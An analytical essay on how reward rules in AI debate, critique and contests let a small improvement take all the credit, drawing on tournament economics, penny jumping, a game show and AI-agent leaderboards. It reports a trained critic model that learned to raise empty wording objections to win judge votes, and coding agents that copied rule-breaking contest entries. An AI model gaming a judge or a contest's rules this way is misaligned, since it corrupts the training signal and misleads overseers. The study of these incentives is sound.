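# Winning by the smallest improvement: credit and reward in AI debate, critique and multi-model review

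## How a small improvement can win the whole reward

In AI oversight, people or other AI systems check what AI systems write and do, so that errors can be found and corrected through training. This gets harder as models improve, because the checker may understand the work less well than the model that produced it. Researchers in scalable oversight look for procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists debate, self-critique and market making among the proposals. Several such procedures have two or more models work on the same problem and reward whichever does best. These procedures need a rule for dividing the credit, and some natural rules let a model that added almost nothing receive all of it.

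In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer and receives a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model so that highly rewarded answers become more likely. For a mathematics problem, the reward can come from an answer key. A summary or a research plan has no key, so developers may let a judge, either a person or another model, set the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, sampled eight verdicts from a small judge model on each answer and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward.

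In debate, two models compete in front of a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which both models answer a question and argue in turns, and the judge names a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

In critique, one model answers and another, the critic, earns its reward by finding faults in the answer. A judge reads both texts before deciding. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge sees the problem, a stronger model's answer and the critic's argument, and its decision becomes the training reward. Kenton and colleagues rewarded each role with its share of the eight votes, so an answer with six votes earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25.

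Multi-model review gives the same work to several models and combines their findings or votes. For example, several agents may search one program for bugs, or several judge models may vote on which of two answers is better. Whoever runs the review then has to decide how much credit each reviewer deserves.

### Three conditions and an example

The margin is how much better the winning entry is than the next best. A participant's marginal contribution is the difference its work makes to the result, given what was already there. The Shapley value, a standard formula for sharing credit, averages that difference over every order in which the participants could have joined. A winner-take-all rule gives the whole reward to the best entry, no matter how small its margin.

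A tiny edge can take everything when three conditions hold together:

- the reward depends on rank and not on margin;
- participants can see rivals' work before they commit to their own;
- a small addition to that work costs less than original work.

Suppose the best answer wins a prize of 10. One agent, the pioneer, spends 6 on an answer of quality 10 and posts it. Another agent, the copier, reads the answer, spends 0.1 and submits a version of quality 10.1. The copier wins the whole prize and nets 9.9, although it contributed only 0.1, about one per cent of the final quality. The pioneer loses 6, but would have netted 4 without the copier.

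A pioneer who expects this does not start. The copier then has nothing to copy, and if it does the work itself, it becomes the pioneer and faces the same risk from the next copier. As a result, no one produces the answer, even though a sponsor was willing to pay 10 for work that costs 6.

Undercutting means taking a rival's visible work, improving it slightly and collecting the reward the rival would have had. Stock traders call one form of it penny jumping, which is bidding slightly more than a waiting order so as to trade first. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) describes the same behaviour in open contests where people and AI agents submit changes to a shared problem and each accepted change becomes the public starting point for the next. In its example, one solver raises the score from 0 to 4, another raises it from 4 to 14, and a copier who adds 0.01 takes the whole $1,000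 reward. At a fixed price of $100 per unit of progress, the copier would have earned $1.

### What a noisy judge changes

The example assumes that the judge can tell 10.1 from 10. A simple model of a judge who sometimes cannot is

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(q1 − q2))),

where q1 and q2 are the qualities of two entries, P(win) is the chance that the judge prefers the entry with quality q1, and k measures the judge's sensitivity. At k = 0 every verdict is a coin flip. As k grows, ever smaller differences settle the result. For the pioneer and the copier it gives these figures:

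| Sensitivity k | Chance that the 0.1 edge wins | Copier's average net | Pioneer's average net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 5.15 | −1.25 |
| 10 | 73.1% | 7.21 | −3.31 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 9.90 | −6.00 |

A very small lead therefore earns full credit only if the judge can reliably detect it. An entry needs a lead of about 2.9/k to win 95 per cent of the time, which is 2.9 units of quality when k = 1 and 0.03 units when k = 100.

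Noise gives the pioneer only limited protection, though. A copy with no improvement ties with the original in quality and wins half the time, so it earns 5 on average and costs nothing. At k = 1, improving the copy's quality by 0.1 raises that average by only 0.25. The noise removes most of the reward for the improvement but not the reward for copying, so the pioneer still loses money.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, fitted this same formula to AI judges comparing pairs of answers, with a separate k for each judge. In one pool of eight judges, k ranged from 0.046 to 3.511. A lead of 0.1 on their fitted quality scale would win 50.1 per cent of the time before the least sensitive judge and 58.7 per cent before the most sensitive. The value of k has meaning only relative to the quality scale. In their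 work it measures how strongly a judge's choices follow the ranking that the formula recovers from all the judges together, so a judge with a high k can still be wrong.

Studies of other judges support this. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally when rating them separately, although reference labels put one ahead. When GPT-5 compared the two answers directly, its choice matched the labels 66.3 per cent of the time where the quality gap was small and 94.1 per cent where it was large. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports average differences of only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale when two judge models scored answers one at a time. When the same judges had to choose between answers, they still picked winners, but often changed their choice when the comparison was repeated.

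Real judges also depart from the formula on near-copies, because they may decide close comparisons on something unrelated to quality. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, showed judges each pair of texts twice, with the order reversed the second time. On excerpts that teachers had ranked for readability, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict for 96 per cent of the pairs furthest apart in rank and 66 per cent of the closest pairs. When it changed its verdict, it nearly always favoured whichever text came first, though on a set of student essays it nearly always favoured the second. With such a judge, a copier may gain more from the position of its text than from its 0.1 advantage in quality, unless the judge sees both orders and the two verdicts count equally.

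The designer of a scheme can raise or lower the effective k without changing the judge. Coarse scores lower it. GPT-5 used only about twenty distinct values on a scale of 0 to 100, and Landesberg found that separate scoring left 59.8 per cent of pairs tied, against 3.9 per cent under direct comparison. Majority voting raises the effective k. If each vote goes to the better entry with probability 52.5 per cent and the votes are independent, a majority of 101 votes picks that entry about 69 per cent of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 94 per cent. Copies of one judge share its biases, so their votes will add less precision than this. Rewarding each entry by its share of the votes, as Kenton and colleagues did, does not amplify a small advantage, since the better entry's average share stays at 52.5 per cent however many votes the judge casts.

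The training algorithm can undo that choice. A standard method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. In its common form, it then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. With two answers, the better one is above the average by half the gap between their rewards, and the standard deviation is also half the gap, so the better answer gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the margin. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, point out that in groups of two this division keeps only the sign of the difference. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 then have the same effect on training as scores of 0.9 and 0.1.

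Larger groups reduce the effect but don't remove it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) shows that the division greatly magnifies very small differences when rewards are noisy and close together. In its experiments, dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation under the name "illusory advantage". A designer who chose a graded reward may therefore in effect be training on rank. This is not undercutting, because the model writes each answer without seeing the others in the group.

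### Why win-or-lose rewards can still draw out effort

Rewarding rank is still not always a mistake. In the classic analysis, *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981), the economists Lazear and Rosen asked why firms pay a large prize to the one employee who wins promotion. In their model, two workers each choose a level of effort μ at a cost C(μ), and each worker's output is μ plus luck. Whoever produces more receives W1 and the other receives W2, regardless of the margin.

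It affects the chance of winning, however. Because luck can tip the result either way, every extra bit of effort makes victory a little more likely, and a worker goes on adding effort until the next bit costs as much as the improved chance is worth. When both workers face the same costs and settle on the same effort, this gives

C′(μ) = (W1 − W2) · g(0).

The left side is the cost of a little more effort. On the right, W1 − W2 is the prize gap and g(0) is the probability density of a tie in luck, which measures how likely the contest is to be close enough for a small gain to decide it. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves the incentive. A wider prize gap can offset this loss. Lazear and Rosen proved that with risk-neutral workers and competing employers, the resulting effort equals the effort under payment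 by output.

For the noisy judge above, k/4 replaces g(0). Suppose the winner gets a prize of 10, the loser gets nothing, and quality q costs q²/2. At k = 1, each agent chooses quality 2.5 at a cost of 3.125 and expects to win half the prize, for an average net of 1.875. At k = 2, the same formula gives quality 5 at a cost of 12.5, which is more than the whole prize, so an agent would do better to submit nothing. Some noise in the judge makes a larger margin worth having, and Lazear and Rosen note in a footnote that such contests are feasible only when chance plays a significant part.

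They also explain why anyone would pay by rank. Rank is often easier to observe than output, and an error that affects both contestants equally, such as a supervisor marking everyone generously, cancels out when they are compared. The same reasons apply to AI judges. Xu and colleagues remark that these judges' direct comparisons tend to be more stable than their grades for single answers.

The analysis so far assumes, as Lazear and Rosen do, that workers commit their effort in advance without knowing who their opponent will be. Suppose instead that the copier can see the pioneer's answer and start from it. If the pioneer reaches quality q, the copier reaches q + 0.1, so the difference between them is 0.1 whatever q is. At k = 1, the pioneer wins 47.5 per cent of the time whether its answer has quality 10 or quality 1. Extra effort raises the quality of both entries equally and doesn't improve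 the pioneer's chance of winning, so the pioneer's best plan is to submit the entry that takes the least effort among those the rules will accept.

That result holds for every value of k. A blunt judge limits the reward the copier can get from its edge, but it cannot restore the pioneer's incentive to work. Stopping the copier from reusing part of the work helps, for example through a rule that publishes a rival's score but keeps the answer private. If the copier could reuse only half of the pioneer's quality, half of each extra unit of quality would count towards the pioneer's lead.

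### Four behaviours that look alike

Complaints that a participant "did very little and got paid" cover at least four different things, and they succeed under different rules.

| Behaviour | What the participant does | When it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting | Improves a rival's visible work slightly and takes the rival's reward | The best entry takes everything |
| Nitpicking | Raises an objection that may be true but does not bear on whether the answer is right or useful | The judge gives weight to such objections |
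| Splitting | Submits one contribution as several | Each accepted entry earns a bonus, or there are several prizes |
| Free-riding | Contributes little or nothing and draws a share | The group divides its reward regardless of who did the work |

Unlike an undercutter, who improves the answer slightly, a nitpicker improves nothing and depends on the judge making a mistake. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained on mathematics problems learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This tactic rarely won a majority of the eight votes but sometimes won a few, and each vote added 0.125 to the critic's reward. Rewarding critics by their share of the votes therefore keeps the reward for a small edge small, but it also rewards objections that lose.

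A solver can profit from splitting even without a rival. In the illustration by Zanolini and Le, a rule that adds $50 for every accepted step pays a solver an extra $50 for cutting one step in two. Under a rule with first and second prizes, the leading solver can enter two genuine steps under two names and take both prizes. The second name is a fake identity, an extra account run by a participant who already has one. Neither trick works under winner-take-all, because there is only one prize, but that rule is the most open to undercutting.

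Sharing a reward leads to free-riding. Lazear and Rosen observe that if workers agreed to split their prizes, effort would fall to zero, because nobody would gain by winning. Similarly, under GRPO, if every answer in a group receives the group's common reward, each answer's reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. A sponsor who responds to undercutting by dividing the prize equally therefore creates a free-riding problem, while one who pays a bonus for every accepted step encourages contributors to split one improvement into several steps.

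### Harm to the answer and harm to the incentive

In the example, the copier raises the quality of the sponsor's final answer from 10 to 10.1. The harm comes later, because the pioneer lost 6 on this problem and so doesn't attempt the next one.

In some settings, the rule exists to create the threat of a slightly better answer. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. If the first debater names a mediocre destination, the second can win by naming a better one, so the first can win only by starting with the best. This pressure is healthy when the models can easily find the best answer and nothing is left to improve, but harmful when good answers are hard to find and there is nearly always room for another 0.1 of improvement.

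Nitpicking can do immediate harm. If the judge accepts an empty objection to a correct answer, the answer counts as wrong, and training steers the answering model away from it. An undercutter can cause similar harm if the judge mistakes polish for quality and prefers an "improved" version that is no better than the original, or is worse.

The incentive can fail even if trained models don't foresee a loss, because reinforcement learning makes careful original answers less frequent when a copier keeps taking the credit and leaving them with low rewards. Any remedy has to be weighed against both kinds of harm. Sealing every entry until all participants have committed protects original work, but it also prevents participants from building on each other's answers, so the extra 0.1 is lost. Sealing also makes participants duplicate effort. If two agents have even chances of winning and each must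 put in effort worth 6, the reward must exceed 12 before both have reason to enter.

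## Stock traders and game-show bidders who win by the smallest step

Stock exchanges display most bids openly because traders need to know what prices are available. US regulators have tried to protect traders who post first by setting a minimum amount by which a later bid must beat an earlier one.

### Price-time priority and penny jumping

A bid on an exchange is an offer to buy up to a certain number of shares at a certain price. Under price-time priority, the highest bid trades first, and among bids at the same price, the earliest trades first. Suppose Ann bids $10.00 for 1,000 shares and Carl makes the same bid a minute later. A seller who arrives with 1,000 shares sells them all to Ann. If Carl instead bids slightly more than $10.00, he buys the shares and Ann keeps waiting.

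How much extra Carl pays to get to the front depends on the minimum step between bids, which traders call the tick size. If the tick size is $0.0001, he can bid $10.0001 and pay $0.10 more for the 1,000 shares than Ann would have, but if it is one cent, he must bid $10.01 and pay $10 more.

Ann's bid also limits Carl's losses. If the price rises by five cents after he buys, he can sell at $10.05. If the market weakens, he can sell to Ann at $10.00 and lose only the step. Let d be the step, D the possible rise and p the chance that the price rises. Carl's average profit per share is then

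p(D − d) − (1 − p)d = pD − d,

so penny jumping pays whenever p is greater than d/D. For a possible rise of five cents, the figures are:

| Minimum step | Cost of stepping ahead of 1,000 shares | Chance of a rise above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | $0.10 | 0.2% |
| $0.001 | $1 | 2% |
| $0.005 | $5 | 10% |
| $0.01 | $10 | 20% |
| $0.05 | $50 | Never pays |

This calculation ignores trading fees and assumes that Carl can reach Ann's bid before she cancels it. It still shows why a tiny step makes time priority almost worthless, because with a step of $0.0001, Carl needs hardly any reason to expect a rise.

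Ann does worse either way, because she misses the shares when the price rises and buys them from Carl when it falls. She may respond by bidding lower or posting fewer shares, which leaves later sellers with fewer buyers. The seller in the example did gain ten cents from Carl's bid, just as the copier's sponsor got a slightly better answer.

A minimum price step fixed in cents protects buyers of low-priced stocks better than buyers of high-priced ones. An order worth $10,000 buys 1,000 shares at $10 but only 20 shares at $500. Outbidding the order by one cent a share costs $10 in the first case and 20 cents in the second.

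### What the US regulator did

US stock markets finished switching from fractions of a dollar to decimal prices in 2001. The usual step between prices fell from a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents, to one cent, and some electronic markets accepted finer steps. In 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 612 of Regulation NMS. The rule bars exchanges and brokers from accepting or displaying orders priced in fractions of a cent for shares at $1.00 or more. For cheaper shares the minimum step is $0.0001.

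To justify Rule 612, the SEC cited data showing that trades at fractions of a cent clustered a tenth of a cent above or below a whole cent, a pattern that penny jumping would produce. The rule applies to orders and quotes, but not to the price of every completed trade. A broker can still get ahead of a public bid cheaply by filling a customer's order at a fraction of a cent better than the displayed price.

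The SEC later tested a larger step on the stocks of smaller companies. Its Tick Size Pilot ran from October 2016 to September 2018 and put about 1,200 stocks into three test groups, while a control group kept the one-cent step. In the first group, traders had to quote prices in multiples of five cents but could still trade at finer prices. In the second, the five-cent step also applied to most trades. The third kept both rules and limited when a trading venue could match a publicly displayed price that it had not displayed itself.

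The test stocks had wider spreads than the control group, meaning a larger gap between the highest price a buyer would pay and the lowest price a seller would accept. They also had more shares waiting at those two prices. Both effects fit the arithmetic above. Stepping ahead became expensive, so waiting in line became more attractive, but anyone who wanted to trade a small amount immediately paid more. The SEC let the pilot expire without making the five-cent step permanent.

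Its next change was in the opposite direction. A one-cent step can block a small but real improvement. Suppose a third buyer values each share at $10.004. That buyer can join the queue behind Ann at $10.00 or bid $10.01, which is more than a share is worth to them. Unless the buyer overpays, a seller of 1,000 shares gets up to $4 less than the buyer would willingly have paid. When many traders are in this position, the spread stays at one cent even though competition would otherwise narrow it.

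In September 2024 the SEC therefore adopted a half-cent step for stocks with narrow spreads. Stocks with a time-weighted average spread of 1.5 cents or less would move to the half-cent step, and the rest would keep the full cent, according to *Reg NMS resized*, a guide by the law firm Davis Polk. The SEC estimated that the smaller step would cover almost 1,800 stocks and about 66 per cent of the shares traded.

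In 2022, the regulator had also proposed smaller steps of $0.001 and $0.002, alongside the $0.005 step. According to Katten, another law firm, public commenters suggested that the plan was too complicated and that a $0.001 step might make it easier to get ahead of other orders. In the example above, that step would have let Carl pass Ann for $1 instead of the $5 he pays with a half-cent step.

As of December 2026, the half-cent step is still not in force. Several parties challenged the 2024 amendments in court, and the SEC suspended part of them during the case. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in October 2025, and the SEC then gave firms until November 2026 to comply. The SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (June 11, 2026) moved the date again, to the first business day of November 2027. The SEC based this delay on the workload of changing trading systems while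 other new rules take effect, and the order contains no new finding about penny jumping.

The half-cent step may change before anyone has to use it. On the day of the delay, the SEC also proposed repealing Rule 611, according to TradeInformer's *SEC extends NMS relief to November 2027, proposes scrapping trade-through rule*. That rule generally prevents an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than another exchange displays, which helps a slightly higher bid attract sellers from across the market. *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported in October that proposals to change Regulation NMS could come in early 2027, and *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) lists the tick size among the rules the SEC plans to rewrite.

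### Bidding last on The Price Is Right

In one round of the American game show The Price Is Right, four contestants guess an item's retail price aloud, one after another. The closest guess that does not exceed the price wins. Contestants call their guesses bids, but the winner gets the item for free.

Suppose the first three bids are $700, $800 and $900, and the last bidder thinks the item costs about $850. A bid of $850 wins if the price is between $850 and $899. A bid of $801 wins if the price is between $801 and $899, so it is better than $850 whatever the bidder believes. The contestant who bid $800 then wins only if the price is exactly $800. The last bidder's best move is always to add one dollar to one of the earlier bids or, if they all seem too high, to bid $1.

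A simpler game shows how little the later player needs to know. Kvam (2018), in *A Probability Model for Strategic Bidding on The Price is Right*, considers two players, where the closest guess wins even if it is too high. The players' private estimates are independent, and each is as likely to be above the true price as below it. The first player announces an estimate, and the second guesses just above or just below it, depending on which side the second player's own estimate falls. The first player wins only when this points the wrong way:

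P(second estimate < first estimate < price) + P(price < first estimate < second estimate) = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4.

The second player therefore wins three times out of four with an estimate no better than the first player's. They only have to judge whether the price is above or below the first guess. This advantage disappears if the players guess at the same time. *Guessing games* (2014) analyses this simultaneous version, keeping the show's penalty for guessing too high and drawing the price evenly between 0 and 1. With two players, neither has an advantage, and an optimal strategy is to choose a guess at random from a particular distribution between 0 and 3/4.

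Real contestants often pass up the advantage. *The Price Is Right, But Are the Bids?* (Berk, Hughson and Vandezande, 1996) studied broadcasts from the mid-1990s. Its main result, as reported in Healy and Noussair's *Non-Technical Summary of "Bidding Behavior in the Price is Right Game"*, is that last bidders either topped a rival by exactly one dollar or bid $1 only 57 per cent of the time. The last bidder won 40 per cent of the games in that sample, according to Kvam's *The Price is Right* (2019). Kvam's earlier paper reports that all four bids were below the price in 42 per cent of the games. In each of those games, one dollar more than the highest earlier bid would have won, so a last bidder who always bid that amount would have won at least 42 per cent of the games.

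Larger samples suggest a bigger gain. Kvam found that last bidders won 41 per cent of 903 games from the 2000–2001 season, and would have won 48.8 per cent by always topping the highest bid by a dollar. The Billfold's *Game Theory and ‘The Price is Right’* (2013) quotes figures for a later set of 1,500 rounds, in which last bidders won 35 per cent and would have won 54 per cent with the same rule. The rule works because contestants tend to guess too low. For the same reason, contestants who bid $1 in the 2000–2001 season won less than one per cent of the time.

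Kvam suggests that some contestants may hold back because cutting off a rival in public looks ruthless. Berk and colleagues found no evidence that concern for fairness changed bidding much. But in a laboratory version of the game, Healy and Noussair found that last bidders cut off rivals much more often when they played anonymously by computer. Face to face, they tended to leave a gap above the rival's bid. Some groups cut each other off often and others almost never did.

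The laboratory players improved slightly over 50 rounds and came much closer to the theoretical strategy when the experimenters simplified the game, so their restraint was partly due to the game's difficulty. It is therefore weak evidence that AI agents would leave a rival's lead alone, since training can repeat a contest far more than 50 times and rewards whatever wins.

Earlier bidders also have reason to change their bids when they expect someone to bid just above them. In one of Kvam's examples, the first two bids are $820 and $850, and the third contestant thinks the item costs $800. Bidding $1 would be best if nobody followed, but the last bidder could then bid $2. The third contestant does best to bid $768, which is low enough to reduce the risk of guessing too high but not so low that the last bidder gains much by bidding just above it. When all four contestants in Kvam's simulations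 allow for one another's bids, the last wins about 57 per cent of the games and the first about 7 per cent. If they all bid their independent estimates, each would win about 23 per cent.

### How far the comparison reaches

The game show meets all three conditions under which a bidder can win everything by a tiny margin: the prize depends only on rank, the last bidder has heard every other bid, and adding a dollar is free. On an exchange, bids are visible and rank decides who trades first, although a large seller may trade with several bidders. Whether a small addition is cheap depends on the minimum step, which Rule 612 changes.

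A minimum step protects earlier bidders on an exchange because traders pay what they bid, so a larger step makes a penny jumper pay the seller more. The game show's one-dollar minimum offers almost no protection, since nobody pays it and a dollar is a tiny part of the range in which the price might fall. A required gap of $100 would at least leave the earlier bidder $100 of that range. A minimum improvement threshold in an AI contest is more like this required gap than an exchange's minimum step, because it forces a copier to find a bigger improvement but does not penalize copying.

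Measurement is a harder problem, because an AI judge has to estimate quality, whereas an exchange can compare $10.01 with $10.00 exactly and the game show can check every bid against a price tag. One verdict from a noisy judge cannot show whether a new answer has cleared a small threshold. Time priority on an exchange puts a bid that only matches Ann's behind hers, so copying her price gains nothing. But an exact copy of an answer can still win before an AI judge, unless the organisers detect the copy and award ties to whoever submitted first.

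Answers also differ in more than one respect. One research plan may be more accurate and another easier to carry out, and there is no fixed rule for weighing accuracy against ease. A copier can then find the quality the judge notices most and improve only that. Contests that score entries with a program avoid some of this trouble because the organisers can require a minimum improvement in the score, but this requirement covers only the qualities the score measures.

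## Public leaderboards where AI agents build on each other's best result

Two contests that opened in March 2026 use programs to score the work of AI agents. Both publish the leading entries and require a new leader to beat the record by a set amount. Entrants in EinsteinArena seek better solutions to open mathematical problems, and entrants in OpenAI's Parameter Golf tried to build small language models that predict text well.

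### How an agent takes first place on EinsteinArena

Researchers at the company Together AI and at Stanford University built EinsteinArena, which is described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026). Each problem has a discussion board, a leaderboard and a verifier, which is a program that scores submitted solutions. Agents can download the verifier and test a solution before they submit it. They can also download other agents' best solutions and start from those.

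This openness makes undercutting easy, so an agent can take first place only by beating the current best score by at least δ, a threshold the designers chose separately for each problem. They wanted δ low enough to encourage agents to keep improving a solution, but high enough that no agent could take the lead through an insignificant change or a rounding difference between computers.

The records show why one threshold would not suit every problem. By May 2026, agents had improved the best known results on 11 problems, by very different amounts:

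| Problem | Earlier record | EinsteinArena's best | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 | 0.00013% |
| Tammes problem, 50 points | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 0.00004% |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 604 | 1.9% |
| Prime number theorem | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 8.0% |

A δ of 0.001 would be 500 times the whole gain on the first problem, but it would hardly matter on the last. The percentages are also a poor guide to importance. The prime number score is a lower bound on a quantity known to equal 1, so the agents closed most of the remaining gap. The Tammes problem is to place 50 points on a sphere as far apart as possible, and nobody knows the optimum, so a gain of 0.0000002 could be nearly all the improvement that was left or a tiny part of it.

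### Who earned the 594th sphere?

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere without overlapping. It is six for circles in a plane and twelve for spheres in ordinary space. In 11 dimensions the exact number is unknown, and the best arrangement before EinsteinArena had 593 spheres.

EinsteinArena first asked for 594. An arrangement is either valid or not, which gives an agent little to work with, so the verifier adds up the overlaps between spheres. Agents try to bring this total down to zero, at which point the arrangement is valid. The work went through four stages:

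| Stage | Total overlap afterwards | Share of the fall from 0.156 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent called Gradient finds a new type of arrangement, and several agents polish it | About 0.156 | (starting point) |
| alpha_omega_agents submits a very different arrangement | 0.0119 | 92% |
| Several agents, including CHRONOS and KawaiiCorgi, refine it | About 10⁻¹⁰ | 8% |
| KawaiiCorgi makes it exact | 0 | Less than a millionth of 1% |

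alpha_omega_agents made the breakthrough on April 8, but the spheres in its arrangement still overlapped slightly. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) describes how, over the following hours, agents refined the arrangement and repeatedly took first place from one another.

KawaiiCorgi then replaced the verifier's formula with a sum of squared errors, which is easier to minimise, and reduced the overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰. It also found that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were almost whole numbers. It rounded them to exact values, which produced a provably valid arrangement.

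The credit depends on what one measures. Nearly all of the reduction in overlap came from alpha_omega_agents, but none of its arrangements were valid. KawaiiCorgi's last step barely reduced the overlap, yet it produced the valid arrangement that set the record. Without the new arrangement, the agents would have kept refining one that was stuck near 0.156, but the new one would have proved nothing without the last step, because its 594 spheres still overlapped.

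In the last step, KawaiiCorgi took a rival's public work from invalid to valid. From the scores alone, this looks like undercutting, because the score improved by only a minute amount. Even a threshold of one billionth would have blocked a move from 10⁻¹⁰ to zero. A designer who sets δ by the size of a score change therefore needs to know whether some small changes matter much more than others.

The history of who built on whom is partly an estimate. Bianchi and colleagues inferred it by comparing features of the submissions, using a similarity cut-off they chose by hand. They credit KawaiiCorgi with the final step, while Together AI's earlier post credits several agents working together.

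The later advance to 604 spheres built on the 594-sphere solution. The organisers had agents extend that solution, and they reached 600 fairly easily using its rounding method. An agent then found that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 spheres. It kept those and added 108 others, whose coordinates were not whole numbers.

James Zou, one of EinsteinArena's creators, said in a talk that individual agents could not have reached this result alone. AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026), a written account of the talk, notes that he gave no controlled comparison to separate the effect of collaboration from that of extra computing. The history shows that agents reused one another's work, but one agent with the same total computing budget might also have succeeded.

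Agents that published a solution did not always lose the lead. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, more than ten agents had submitted 22 constructions by mid-April without beating the one from Together AI's own agents. On the second autocorrelation inequality, an agent called JSAgent overtook ClaudeExplorer while Together AI was writing its post. ClaudeExplorer later regained the lead by representing the solution in four times as much detail, which raised the score from 0.962214 to 0.962643.

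### Parameter Golf and a threshold for noisy scores

EinsteinArena's verifiers give nearly the same score every time, but a language model's score varies from one training run to the next. In Parameter Golf, contestants had ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a model that, together with its code, fitted into 16 megabytes. More than 1,000 people sent over 2,000 submissions, and the vast majority mentioned using coding agents, according to OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us*.

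A new record had to improve on the old one by at least 0.005 nats. A nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If the actual next token had probability p, the model's loss on it is −ln p nats, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.693 nats. Lowering the average loss by 0.005 nats means giving the correct tokens about 0.5 per cent more probability on average.

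The leaderboard used a different unit, bits per byte, which allows comparison between models with long and short tokens. One nat is 1.443 bits, so Mintlify, a site that hosts documentation for the contest, converts the threshold to about 0.0072 bits per byte. That conversion is correct only if the 0.005 nats are measured per byte. One contestant's conversion implies that they are measured per token, at about 3.2 bytes per token, which puts the threshold at about 0.0023 bits per byte.

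Contestants also had to show the gain at p < 0.01. Two training runs of the same program give slightly different scores because they start from different random numbers, so contestants ran each program several times. The test compares the measured lead with the scatter between runs:

t = (lead − 0.005) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two programs' scores in nats, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. A large t gives a small p, which is the probability of measuring a lead at least this big if the true gain were only 0.005 nats. Mintlify notes one exception: contestants who made training faster without changing the underlying model did not have to pass the test.

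The organisers applied a much looser standard near the end. *Update Parameter Golf leaderboard with BOS fix* (cocohearts, 2026) used a cut-off of p < 0.25 to decide which entries belonged in the record history. The new top entry averaged 1.060755 bits per byte over six runs, against 1.06145 over three runs for the previous leader. The new entry's author estimated the lead at about 0.0015 nats and calculated p ≈ 0.13 for whether there was any gain. With the same number of runs and the same scatter, the published rule would have required a measured lead of nearly 0.009 nats.

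The looser cut-off matters when many people submit near-copies. If 20 exact copies of the leading program each take an independent test for any gain, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7 per cent, at the looser cut-off, compared with 18 per cent at p < 0.01. Adding the 0.005-nat requirement makes an exact copy very unlikely to pass.

The size requirement also excludes copies that are only slightly better. Another contestant took the new leader's program, changed two settings and later adjusted how the model adapted during testing. With the same three random starting points as the leader, this version scored better each time, by 0.00076 bits per byte on average. Comparing the runs in matched pairs gives p ≈ 0.002, so the gain was probably real. The version would have passed a significance test alone, but measured per token, its gain was only about 0.0017 nats, a third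 of the required amount.

OpenAI reports that many submissions were small changes to top entries. This often helped, because good ideas spread quickly and other people refined them. OpenAI praised one entry for combining earlier contestants' improvements cleanly and then getting a deeper model to work. But agents also copied high-scoring entries that broke the rules and kept developing the same invalid approaches. The organisers received hundreds of submissions on some days, so they built an AI tool to flag suspicious ones for human review.

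A threshold does not stop this kind of copying, because invalid entries can win by large margins. Maio's *Return to the Competition* describes reaching 0.9642 bits per byte with an n-gram cache, which predicts text from short sequences of tokens it has already seen. The organisers banned the technique retroactively on March 27. The best accepted score in CodeSOTA's *Research graph* (2026), an independent record of the contest, is 1.0565. The banned entry would have beaten it by about 0.09, at least twelve times the threshold.

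Contestants also disagreed about priority. One entry opened with a weaker score than a rival's and improved later, but its place in the record history initially pushed the rival out. After complaints, cocohearts judged priority by when the code and evidence for each score had appeared, and restored the rival. Another entry missed the cut-off but received credit through later entries that built on it. Such an acknowledgement records whose work a leader used but does not give that person a place on the leaderboard.

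### The case for small steps

The NanoGPT speedrun is an older contest in which people train a small language model to a fixed loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible, also on eight H100 processors. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, studied its record history. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43. That is a 31-fold speedup, or a compounded average of about 4.6 per cent per record.

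METR used Claude Code, a coding agent, to help classify each record by how original its idea was and where the idea came from. Only one of the first 20 records introduced an idea invented in the contest, but a third of the later ones did, for a total of about 20 among the 77 records. The others applied or adapted existing work, for example by using a newly released software library.

These less original records produced most of the speedup. Imported ideas made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total 31-fold speedup. METR also rated the contributions by depth. Shallow and moderate ones account for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

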